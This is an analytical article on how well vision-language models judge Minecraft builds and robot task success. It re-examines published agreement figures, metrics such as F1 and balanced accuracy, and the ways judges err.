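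Four agents make six pairs per instruction, or 120 pairs in all. GPT-4V agreed with the human majority on 75 of them (62.5%), while random guessing would match it on about 60. If each side wins about half the time, kappa is only 0.25. A pair that split the 49 people 25 to 24 counts as much here as a unanimous one, so some of GPT-4V's disagreements with the majority may be on builds that people also found hard to rank.

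Agreement was slightly higher, at 67%, when Zhang and colleagues compared total scores, and it ranged from 52% to 71% on the separate aspects. Ties probably lower these figures, because a tie in just one of the two sets of scores counts as disagreement. The model's scores out of ten often tie, while averages over 49 people almost never do.

A judge can also learn little about functionality from a screenshot, because a solid house and a hollow one can look the same from outside. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V, which also wrote building code for one of the agents, sometimes produced a house that was a solid block with no interior.

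Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the judge reliable, mainly because it ranked the four agents much as people did. GPT-4V and the human raters agreed on first and second place but ordered the bottom two differently. With one of six pairs out of order, Kendall's tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. In the baseline, GPT-4 wrote code straight from the instruction. GPT-4V rated all three new agents above this baseline, but people rated one of them slightly below it, which affects one of the study's conclusions.

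Chen and Gao (2025), in *APT*, reported a much closer match. They used GPT-4o as the judge and nearly the same scoring prompt, with creativity in place of quality. GPT-4o also designed the builds, which may have biased its scores. The five tasks were a wooden house, a snow pyramid, a village house copied from a picture, a watchtower with automatic lighting and a two-floor mansion. Twenty-two people graded builds that the agent had made with and without a memory of its earlier projects. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.988 (Pearson) and 0.903 (Spearman).

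Chen and Gao don't state how many points went into these correlations. Five tasks in two versions would give ten average scores, and the Spearman figure fits that number. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. With $n = 10$ and squared differences that add up to 16, $\rho$ is 0.903. No smaller number of untied items can produce that value.

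If the correlation does rest on ten averages from five very different tasks, a judge's scores could correlate strongly with people's even if it couldn't tell a good build from a slightly worse one. Suppose people rate two versions of each task, scoring them 8 and 12 on the first task, 28 and 32 on the second, and so on up to 88 and 92. A judge that gives the same scores but swaps them within each task would pick the wrong version every time. Yet its Pearson correlation with people would be 0.99 and its Spearman correlation 0.94, both higher than the figures in *APT*.

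Chen and Gao's judge was probably much better than this one. Memory raised scores by 47.3% on average, so the two versions of a build must often have been easy to tell apart. But the correlation mostly reflects large differences, such as that between the wooden house, which scored 97.8%, and the village house, which scored 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues set a harder test, because they always compared two attempts at the same instruction, as a researcher does when choosing between two agents.

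### How MCU grades a recording

The largest check of a Minecraft judge is in *MCU*, whose current version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Its grader, AutoEval (unrelated to the robot system of the same name), uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and grades in two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads the task and writes criteria for it, before seeing any attempt. The criteria fall under six dimensions:

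| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Task progress | Whether the agent completed the key steps |
| Action control | Whether it avoided useless or unrelated actions |
| Error recognition | Whether it noticed and fixed its mistakes |
| Creative attempts | Whether it tried anything inventive |
| Task efficiency | Whether it avoided delay and repetition |
| Material usage | Whether it used the right materials |

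For "build a house", the prompt gives four walls, a roof and a door as an example of task progress. Creative attempts might include unusually shaped rooms or distinctive furniture.

In the second stage, GPT-4o receives the criteria and every 30th frame of the recording. If the recording matches the game's 20 frames per second, that is one image every 1.5 seconds. For each dimension, GPT-4o must describe the evidence before choosing a score. The main text gives five levels, from 0 for very poor to 1 for excellent in steps of 0.25, but the prompt in the appendix uses bands, such as 0.1 to 0.3 for behaviour that barely fits a rule.

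In one example, the agent had to build a snow golem, a creature that comes to life when a player puts a carved pumpkin on two stacked snow blocks. The agent stacked the blocks and added the pumpkin, but no golem appeared. GPT-4o gave partial credit for progress and materials, and none for creativity. It gave the second-lowest level for efficiency, error recognition and action control, the last because the agent had scattered extra snow blocks.

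This design grades how the agent worked more than what it built. Three of the six dimensions (action control, error recognition and efficiency) concern the process, so an agent that builds a beautiful house clumsily could score badly on all three. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore artistic qualities when scoring progress. A build's appearance can therefore count only under creative attempts, where the example criteria for decorating a tree include colour coordination and symmetry. In *Creative Agents*, by contrast, GPT-4V judged the finished building without information about how the agent had made it.

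Criteria written in advance can also be too narrow. A judge that looks for four walls might mark down a round house, although the instruction doesn't ask for a square one. According to the benchmark's paper, GPT-4o did worse without task-specific criteria, so the criteria seem to help overall.

### What "91.5% alignment" measures

*MCU*'s headline figure, "91.5% alignment with human ratings", comes from comparisons in which players watched two recordings of the same task and chose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". The researchers kept only the 236 pairs where the answer was "A is better" or "B is better".

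The table shows F1 scores for predicting which recording people preferred. MineCLIP is an older model that measures how well a video matches a text. MiniCPM and JarvisVLA are open models that replaced GPT-4o in the grader.

| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
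| JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o did well on building tasks, scoring 23 points higher than the next judge. It was weakest on crafting, where the result may be a small icon in a menu, and MiniCPM beat it by 18 points. *MCU* doesn't give the number of pairs in each column, but an even split would be about 47 pairs each. With so few, a judge that sometimes makes mistakes could still get the perfect scores reported for survival and exploration.

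The average of 84.0 is also GPT-4o's F1 for task progress, so this table probably covers that dimension alone. The headline is the mean over all six:

$$\frac{84 + 96 + 86 + 100 + 92 + 91}{6} = 91.5$$

The lowest of the six figures, 84, is for progress, the dimension closest to task success. The 100 for creativity raises the mean from 89.8 to 91.5. The 84 and the 85 are therefore better measures than the mean of whether the judge can tell which agent got further with a build.

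An F1 score also differs from an agreement rate, although *MCU* describes it as one. MineCLIP's F1 on exploration is 0, but a judge can get that score and still be right about half the time. This happens if it always picks the second recording and "the first is better" is the positive class. If a judge errs equally often in each direction, F1 and agreement are close, so GPT-4o's agreement rate may not be far from its F1 scores.

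Leaving out ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad matters more, because it removes the hardest cases. *MCU* doesn't report how many pairs this excluded. If there were 100, and the judge recognised half of them as ties or joint failures, agreement would fall from 84% on the other 236 pairs to 74% on all 336. The remaining pairs may also be unusually easy to judge, since some compare an agent with a human player.

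The benchmark reports the average progress of four agents on five building tasks, including a pillar, a waterfall and a snow golem, and 18 of the 20 averages are below 0.5. A researcher comparing two such agents would mostly be comparing pairs of poor builds, which are the pairs most likely to have been left out of the test.

The paper is also unclear about which of two judging methods it used, and the two could give different results. According to the main text, GPT-4o scored each recording separately and the higher score won. But the appendix includes a prompt that shows the judge both recordings, asks it to choose between them, and discourages ties on four of the six dimensions.

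### Why creativity scores both best and worst

The players also rated single recordings, and *MCU* correlates those ratings with GPT-4o's scores. Creativity has the lowest correlation, although it had a perfect F1 in the comparisons between recordings. The last column gives an estimate of the number of data points, calculated from the published correlations and p-values, which together determine that number for a standard two-sided test.

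| Dimension | F1 in pairs | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Implied data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 105 |
| Action control | 96 | 0.76 | 0.67 | about 95 |
| Error recognition | 86 | 0.68 | 0.62 | about 85 |
| Creativity | 100 | 0.63 | 0.56 | about 70 |
| Efficiency | 92 | 0.75 | 0.67 | about 85 |
| Materials | 91 | 0.70 | 0.63 | about 105 |

One likely reason for the contrast is that most recordings contain nothing creative. On a standard set of 100 tasks in their easier versions, the four agents averaged between 5.2% and 6.4% for creative attempts. The players who compared recordings could mark, for each dimension, that neither agent had done anything relevant. If the researchers excluded those answers too, the creativity score is based on the few pairs in which one side clearly tried something creative and the other didn't. Such pairs are easy to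 judge, for example when a human player decorates a cave and an agent doesn't.

A judge giving ratings can't avoid deciding how much credit a flower pot deserves, or whether an odd-looking wall is deliberate or a mistake. It also has to apply the same scale to different tasks, whereas both recordings in a pair show the same task. Two judges could agree on every clear pair and still use the scale very differently.

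People also find these builds hard to grade. When two players rated the same recording, their scores correlated at 0.83 for task progress but only 0.69 for creativity. GPT-4o's correlations with people were slightly lower, at 0.78 and 0.63. Given the implied numbers of data points, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4o's correlations are roughly 0.69 to 0.85 for progress and 0.46 to 0.75 for creativity. Both intervals include the correlation between players, so the data can't show that GPT-4o was a worse rater than another player.

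They also don't show that GPT-4o was as good. If each recording's human score came from one player, the highest correlation any judge could be expected to reach is about $\sqrt{0.83} = 0.91$ for progress and $\sqrt{0.69} = 0.83$ for creativity. Dividing GPT-4o's correlations by these ceilings gives 0.86 and 0.76. By this estimate, disagreement among players explains part of the low creativity correlation, but GPT-4o also agreed less with the players' shared opinion on creativity than on progress.

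None of these correlations is specific to building. *MCU* combines about 50 tasks, including combat and mining, and a judge could score those accurately but houses poorly. This affects some of the benchmark's conclusions about agents. STEVE-1, an agent that follows text instructions, averaged 38.4% progress on tasks with a programmable goal and 22.6% on creative ones. *MCU* takes this as evidence that creative tasks are harder. They probably are, but a judge that is stricter on creative tasks would produce the same gap.

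### When the judge decides whether to try again

Researchers can check a model's verdicts on simple structures against the blocks in the game. In *VoyagerVision*, GPT-4o judges builds from a single screenshot and a text summary of the game. Smyth and Suglia had their agent attempt five structures ten times each, then inspected the game worlds to see which verdicts were right.

| Structure | Judge: success | Actual successes | True failures passed |
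|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 | 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 | 0 of 8 |
| Stairs | 6 | 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Nether portal | 1 | 1 | 0 of 9 |
| Pyramid | 4 | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 2 of 32 |

The judge labeled 20 of the 50 attempts successes, and 18 of them were. Smyth and Suglia do not report any successful build that it rejected. If there were none, its recall was 1 and its specificity was 0.94, which is better than most of the robot judges described earlier. The agent's reported success rate was 40%, and its actual rate was 36%.

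Both errors were on pyramids, the structure that is hardest to see whole from the ground. If the two errors had been distributed at random among the 32 failures, the chance of both being on pyramids would be about 6%. Pyramids may therefore be harder to judge, but two errors are too few to measure how often the judge misjudges complicated shapes.

The tasks were also far from open-ended. The wall had to be four blocks high and four long, and the pyramid's three tiers had set sizes. The test shows that GPT-4o could usually recognise a simple shape, but not whether it could rate an open-ended build such as a cottage.

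False positives are more likely over a whole task than in a single test, because the agent gets up to three tries by default and stops as soon as the judge passes a build. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad builds and its errors are independent, an agent whose three tries would all produce bad builds has a 14% chance of getting one passed. The system then saves the faulty code as a skill to reuse.

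Smyth and Suglia also let the agent choose its own building projects. Over 12 runs, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures, and 39% of its building attempts succeeded. These figures seem to depend only on GPT-4o's judgments, because Smyth and Suglia describe checking the game world only for the five set structures.

### MineAnyBuild's critic

In *MineAnyBuild*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on about 4,000 tasks, roughly half of them questions about images. For the building tasks, a model writes a blueprint, a three-dimensional grid of numbers in which each number stands for a type of block. Software builds it in the game, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the result.

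GPT-4.1 receives pictures of the finished build. According to the *Supplementary Material for “MineAnyBuild”*, the team records the build with a Minecraft add-on called Replay Mod, renders a video and extracts frames. This takes manual work, but Prismarine-viewer, the automatic tool that supplied the screenshots in *VoyagerVision*, left out stairs and slabs in the versions of Minecraft that the team tried. Builders often use those blocks for roofs, so a judge could have marked down a complete house because its picture had no roof.

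What else the critic sees depends on the task. When a model has to plan a building from an instruction and a reference picture, GPT-4.1 also receives an image of a version made by a person. The prompt tells it to treat that version as an 8 and to grade the new build from 1 to 10 on completeness, complexity and overall look. When the instruction gives the position of every block, the human version counts as a 10 and the only criterion is how well the build follows the instruction. For creativity tasks there is no reference picture, and GPT-4.1 grades five aspects:

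- creativity
- completeness
- complexity
- structure
- overall look

Each scale has a description at 1, 5 and 10. For creativity these are "boring, dull", "mediocre, normal" and "blue sky thinking, inspiring".

A reference picture gives the critic, GPT-4.1, something to compare with, but it also makes the human score an assumption, because the prompt fixes that score at 8 in advance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at planning buildings, averaged 3.53, but this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 found human builds more than twice as good. The prompts also include a sample answer with grades filled in, all of them 8 in the planning task. They tell the critic to ignore these grades, but its own may still drift towards them.

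Wei and colleagues combine the grades into a weighted score for each task and give 0 to any blueprint that the software can't build. This rule has a large effect on the results. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, averaged 0.24 at planning buildings, below the critic's lowest grade of 1. If the weighted score keeps the critic's scale, at least 76% of the model's blueprints must have received an automatic 0. Its average is therefore a poor measure of how GPT-4.1 graded its buildings.

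The rule may also change the order of the stronger models. Only 73.81% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's blueprints were usable, partly because it often wrote grids with too many dimensions. It averaged 2.71 on creativity, compared with 3.24 for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the same share of its creative blueprints was usable, the ones the critic rated averaged about 3.67. Counting broken blueprints as failures is reasonable, but it makes the score measure correct formatting as well as creativity.

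The evidence that GPT-4.1's grades match human opinion is thin. Wei and colleagues say they tested creativity with both critic models and human evaluations, and they mention the difficulty of getting raters to agree. But they give no figure in the main paper for agreement between the critic and people, and they state in its checklist that the work involved no research with human subjects. In the supplementary material, they list the scoring system among the benchmark's limitations and concede that it is less reliable and stable than a model trained for evaluation. The top two creativity scores, 3.24 and 3.10, are also close enough that the difference could depend on variation in GPT-4.1's grades for the same build.

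### Checking builds with code

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a VLM judge by asking only for things that code can check. An expert wrote the benchmark's 723 construction instructions, and code checks their requirements against the game's record of every block. Many builds can satisfy the same instruction. For example, a request for a two-storey frame might specify concrete, stairs and the height between floors, but leave the rest to the builder.

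The checks cover accuracy, safety and planning. For accuracy, code counts the blocks of each material, measures the dimensions and tests the shape. An arch, for instance, must have curved upper and lower surfaces. For safety, a search starts at the ground and moves from block to block through touching faces, and any block it can't reach is floating. For planning, the code checks the order in which the agent placed its materials, for example whether the roof went up before the columns.

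Lee and colleagues also simulate the forces in a structure. They find the highest stress in any block, $\sigma_{\max}$, and compare it with the highest stress in a good human design, $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{stability} = \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)$$

In one task, the agent had to support a flat roof on five columns as stably as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the middle column right beside another one, and the stress peaked at about 140 megapascals. With evenly spaced columns the peak was about 60, so the agent's design would score $60/140 = 0.43$. A VLM given a screenshot might notice the uneven spacing, but it couldn't calculate the resulting stress.

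The table shows some results for three models released in 2025 and for human builders. The human figures may be based on fewer tasks, because Lee and colleagues recommend a 25-task subset when evaluation is expensive.

| Check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 84.5% | 92.7% | 70.4% | 97.8% |
| Shape | 55.8% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Size | 68.1% | 77.0% | 52.8% | 91.7% |
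| No floating blocks | 85.0% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 98.3% |
| Structural stability | 57.1% | 50.7% | 42.7% | 93.9% |

These results are more useful for finding faults than a single grade out of ten. GPT-5 mini was the best of the three at choosing materials but the worst at avoiding floating blocks, and an overall score could hide both facts. The code also doesn't depend on camera angle. A similar check of each tier's width would have caught the two bad pyramids that GPT-4o passed in *VoyagerVision*.

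The drawback of checking builds with code is that every goal has to be measurable. Lee and colleagues include "creative" requests, but these ask for an asymmetrical building or one with several ceiling heights. Code can confirm that a building is asymmetrical, but a shapeless heap would pass the same check. Judging whether a sandstone palace looks like a palace still requires a person or a VLM.

Code could check the blocks while a VLM judges the appearance, much as Fang and colleagues split the grading of their Blender scenes. Their newer judge matched human preferences about 20 percentage points more often than GPT-4V did in *Creative Agents*. The gap doesn't measure progress between the two models, because the scenes and human panels were different, but it is a reason not to assume that a current judge would do as badly on Minecraft houses as GPT-4V did in 2023.

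## Judging whether a robot completed its task

Success detectors for robots used to be classifiers, each trained for one task and one camera. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind instead trained Flamingo, an early VLM, to answer yes-or-no questions about short clips, such as whether the robot successfully inserted the gear. The clips came from human-labelled recordings. On inserting a medium gear, a purpose-built classifier had a balanced accuracy of 98.4%, and Flamingo had 94.4%. With images from a different camera, the classifier fell to 53.1%, close to guessing, but Flamingo fell only to 89.8%. In a simulated household, Flamingo scored near chance without the extra training, and even with it reached only 59.3% on unfamiliar tasks. People disagree enough about such episodes that a human rater would score about 88%. Most judges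 in use today are general-purpose models with no training for this job.

### 14 datasets, one question

*FailBench*, from September 2026, is the broadest check of these judges. Navasardyan and colleagues selected its 14 sources, two of them simulated, from about 30 collections of robot recordings. The 13 judges assessed whether the robot completed its task in each of 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 were failures and 1,021 were successes.

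The labels came with the datasets, and people didn't assign all of them, so a correct answer doesn't always mean agreement with a person. People clearly assigned the labels for 839 attempts in four datasets. Programmed checks in simulators labelled another 600, but Lyu and colleagues found errors in such checks in simulated kitchens. For 334 attempts in four more datasets, the label follows from how someone produced the failure. A person steering the arm made a mistake on purpose, a script fixed the outcome, or researchers altered a successful attempt so that the arm handled the wrong object or left it in the wrong place.

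The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the judges. REFLECT contains only failures, so its row gives the share that each judge recognised.

| Dataset | Attempts | Origin of the label | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RH20T | 300 | Operator's rating | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ArmnetBench | 300 | Operator beside the robot | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| UR5-Fail | 139 | People who described the failures | 0.84 | 0.76 |
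| RoboArena | 100 | Evaluator running the robot | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RoboMeterSim | 300 | Simulator | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| SimplerEnv | 300 | Simulator | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BotFails | 144 | Mistakes made on purpose | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| RoboFAC | 60 | Mistakes made on purpose | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| BridgeData V2-Fail | 100 | Altered successful attempts | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| REFLECT | 30 | Scripted failures | 0.40 | 0.53 |
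| RoboReward | 100 | Quality scores from 1 to 5 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| REASSEMBLE | 124 | Labels on steps of an assembly | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| PhAIL | 80 | Recorded outcome | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| RoboMeter | 120 | Undocumented, then reviewed | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Staged failures may be easier to recognise than accidental ones, because the staging can leave a visible trace. Three quarters of the failures here happened naturally. Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the doubtful cases that would come up in ordinary use.

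### How well the judges did

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from 2025, had the highest mean balanced accuracy, 0.77. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.75, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.69. The mean leaves out REFLECT and gives every other dataset equal weight, so the 60 attempts from RoboFAC count as much as the 300 from RH20T. When Navasardyan and colleagues pooled all the attempts instead, Gemma scored higher than Gemini, 0.76 to 0.74.

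The four datasets whose labels clearly came from people are the best guide to agreement with human observers. On these, all three models average between 0.70 and 0.75, and Gemini 3 Flash's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from eight points to less than two.

The same judge can do well on one dataset and poorly on another. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy ranges from 0.60 to 0.90. Some of that spread is noise, because PhAIL contains only 13 successes and changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by almost four points. Much of the spread is real, since Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.60 on RH20T, which has 300 attempts. RH20T's operators rated attempts from 0 to 9, and the benchmark counts any rating of 2 or higher as a success, so a judge that rejects a clumsy but completed attempt is marked wrong.

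Simulated datasets were only 1.3 points easier than real ones on average, and the judges ranked in almost the same order on both, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. But a single simulator can still give a misleading ranking. On SimplerEnv, for example, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 0.79 and beat both of the overall leaders.

The hardest dataset was REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers a robot arm through assembly steps on a standard test board. In these contact-dependent tasks, success may require a part to be aligned or fully seated. None of the 13 judges scored above 0.60, and their average was 0.52. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest this is because the parts are small and the judge may need to know how the parts on this particular board fit together.

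The 0.60 limit is approximate. With 124 attempts, the standard error is about 0.04, and Gemma scored 0.61 when the team reran it with settings chosen to reduce randomness. Cropping the images to the decisive area raised the scores by only two or three points. Still, a researcher using any of these judges to compare assembly policies would get labels not much better than chance.

The judges often made errors on different attempts from one another, but a majority vote of the best three helped only a little. Gemma's written reasoning tended to end in a verdict of "success" when the evidence was unclear.

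All the attempts in the benchmark come from arms with two-finger grippers working on a tabletop. The results may not hold for humanoids, mobile robots or hands with several fingers.

### Why the specialised detectors did worse

Five of the 13 judges are specialised detectors, which other teams made by training a general-purpose VLM further on robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking. Navasardyan and colleagues then ran each detector's original model with the same prompt and images, which isolates the effect of the extra training.

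| Detector | Original model | Detector's mean | Original's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The gaps for Guardian and FailSense are too small to be meaningful, and FailSense's original model already performed close to chance. The other three detectors lost between four and nine points.

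Guardian's results show one likely reason. Its developers also built two of the datasets, UR5-Fail and BridgeData V2-Fail. Guardian scored 0.742 on the first and 0.850 on the second, compared with 0.578 and 0.560 for its original model. On the other eleven datasets, Guardian averaged 0.596 and the original model averaged 0.639. Guardian seems to have learned to recognize failure in recordings like those in its developers' datasets, but to have become somewhat worse at judging other recordings.

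The same thing can happen with a newer and much larger training set. Chen trained an open model on 52,598 robot episodes. On 268 attempts by SO-101 arms, a low-cost type included in the training data, balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 attempts from labs and robots outside that data, it fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, which could be chance. During training, Chen penalised the model for moving too far from its original answers on some of the data. A version trained without the penalty did worse on the unfamiliar attempts, with an AUROC of 0.847 instead of 0.890. Chen trained each version only once, so this difference may be luck, but it fits the idea that narrow training can erase useful general knowledge.

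RoboFAC-7B scores poorly because it calls nearly everything a failure. Poor transfer doesn't explain its low scores, since even on its own dataset it scored 0.533, compared with 0.683 for its original model.

### How 81% accuracy can be close to guessing

RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy is 80.6%, which is hard to square with a balanced accuracy of 0.53 on the same dataset. The explanation is the mix of outcomes. Navasardyan and colleagues drew 30 failures and 30 successes from that dataset. The detector called all 30 failures failures, but it also called 28 of the 30 successes failures. With success as the positive class, its recall is $2/30$ and its specificity is $30/30$:

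$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{30} + \frac{30}{30}\right) = 0.533$$

The published test used 244 successes and 960 failures, so about 80% of the attempts were failures. The same two rates then give

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{244 \times \frac{2}{30} + 960 \times \frac{30}{30}}{1204} = 0.811$$

This is within half a point of the published figure. A program that ignored the video and always answered "failure" would score $960/1204 = 79.7\%$. At these rates, Cohen's kappa is about 0.10 on the published mix of successes and failures, only slightly better than chance agreement.

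REFLECT also gives an advantage to models that tend to label attempts as failures, because all 30 of its examples are failures. RoboFAC-7B recognised every one, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.40, but the dataset can't show how often RoboFAC-7B would mistake a success for a failure.

ViFailback-8B also answers "failure" to almost everything. Its developers' test set has 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" would score 89.0%, one point below the 90.0% they reported for the original model.

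### Open-ended household tasks

The goals in *FailBench* are mostly specific, such as putting an object in a box. Dai and colleagues tested judges on vaguer instructions, such as creating a tidy arrangement on a table. They collected five episodes for each of 20 instruction templates. Three VLMs judged each episode by comparing pictures from before and after it, and three people labelled the same 100 episodes. The last column of the table shows how much each judge's count of successes would differ from the human count.

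| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives | Change in success count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 79% | 13 | 8 | +5 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 75% | 11 | 14 | −3 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 84% | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Majority of the three | 85% | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The majority vote agreed with people on only one more episode than the best single judge did, but it required three times as many queries. Its success count was also the furthest from the human count, tied with GPT-5.6-Luna's, because most of its errors were in the same direction. Claude-Haiku-4.5 made the most mistakes, but its success count was the closest to the human count because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

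Dai and colleagues don't report how many episodes people judged successful. If it was about a third, as in their main benchmark, the majority vote had a recall of about 0.70 and a specificity of about 0.93. It would then have missed nearly a third of the successes, despite its 85% agreement with people.

The judge in the main benchmark was instead too generous, putting all three agents' success rates four or five points above the human figures. In one episode, the agent had to move objects from the right side of a table to the left, and the judge passed the attempt even though the objects ended up on the right. Since one set of judges was too generous and another too strict on the same kind of task, a correction worked out for one judge can't simply be applied to another.

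The models did better at deciding in advance whether a task was feasible, meaning that the scene had the right objects and enough space. A vote of three VLMs matched the human consensus on 92 of 100 proposed tasks. Dai and colleagues think judging the result is harder because the model must compare two scenes in detail and interpret a loose goal. That is plausible, but with 100 cases in each test, the seven-point gap could also be due to chance.

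The vote agreed with people on 92% of the proposed tasks overall, but it did worse on the infeasible ones. People considered 61 of the tasks feasible and 39 infeasible. The vote accepted 60 of the feasible tasks, but also 7 (18%) of the infeasible ones. Unanimous acceptances were more reliable than split ones. People disagreed with 2 of the 33 unanimous acceptances and 5 of the 34 that passed by two votes to one.

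Dai and colleagues kept human ratings as the main measure for their open-ended tasks and treat the VLM scores as a supplement.

### Judging success and quality together

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, May 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on judging success and then grading the quality of successful runs. The test used 1,032 simulated videos of four tasks, half successes and half failures. The success prompt included the robot's instruction and asked for "Successful" or "Failure" without defining either.

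They report precision $p$ and recall $r$. Because each task has equal numbers of successes and failures, specificity follows from these:

$$\text{specificity} = 1 - r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The specificity and balanced accuracy below are approximate, since they come from averages over ten runs.

| Task | Judge | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
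| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Pick up | GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Put in | GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Put on | GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a higher F1 score than GPT-4.1 on two of the four tasks, but GPT-4.1 has higher balanced accuracy on all four. F1 favours lenient judges. Calling every video a success would give an F1 score of 0.67 here, which is higher than either model's score on the first task.

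The two models also judge more differently than these averages show. Half of the runs on the first task succeeded, but GPT-4.1's verdicts imply a success rate of about 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's imply about 65%. The prompt doesn't define "near" exactly, so the models may have interpreted it differently. Outright mistakes were also common. In one video, the robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction specified a Pepsi can, and the model answered "Successful".

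Saurabh and colleagues also tried four open models in a pilot test and dropped them, because they called every video a success.

Grading the quality of a run was harder than judging whether it succeeded. The models graded quality as high, medium or low, using the same rules as the human raters. GPT-4.1 matched the human grade in 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it in 21% to 30%. Random choice among three equally common grades would be right a third of the time. Some of the errors probably come from failed runs that the model had wrongly passed, since no quality grade is correct for those.

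To separate near misses from serious errors, Saurabh and colleagues defined a distance

$$d = d_c + d_q$$

where $d_c$ is 2 if the success verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $d_q$ is the gap between the two grades on a scale from 0 (failure) to 3 (high quality). Calling a failure a high-quality success gives the maximum of 5. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.84 and 1.86, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 1.79 and 2.51. GPT-4.1 was therefore often only about one grade off, at least when putting objects in or on something.

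Both models tended to miss hesitation, vibration and unstable grasps, the details that separate one grade from another. They also put too much weight on the final state, so a clumsy run could get a high grade if it ended well.

The models' confidence is little help in finding their errors. On average, both models gave their success verdicts a probability of about 0.98 or more. The correlation between uncertainty and distance never exceeded 0.32, and for GPT-4.1 it was close to zero on two tasks. A lab that sent only the low-confidence verdicts to a person would therefore miss many mistakes. Each verdict cost about three cents and took seven seconds, so the advantages of these judges are price and scale. For a handful of videos, Saurabh and colleagues consider people faster and more reliable.

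### The strongest models of late 2026

*FailBench* didn't include the strongest models available when it appeared, so its scores don't show the best that current judges can do. Chen tested four of the newer models in October 2026. Each received four frames from one camera and gave a probability of success, with 0.5 as the cutoff. The first two columns of scores are balanced accuracy, and the last is plain accuracy.

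| Judge | SO-101 arms (268 attempts) | Other labs and robots (459) | Clear community videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 92.6% |

The SO-101 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of the sources in *FailBench*. There, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71, GPT-4o 0.69 and Gemma 0.78, although they received three camera views. The newer models did much better, scoring about 0.92 to 0.93 from four frames. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of attempts, since Navasardyan and colleagues used only the most successful policy, whose failures may be harder to spot, while Chen used seven.

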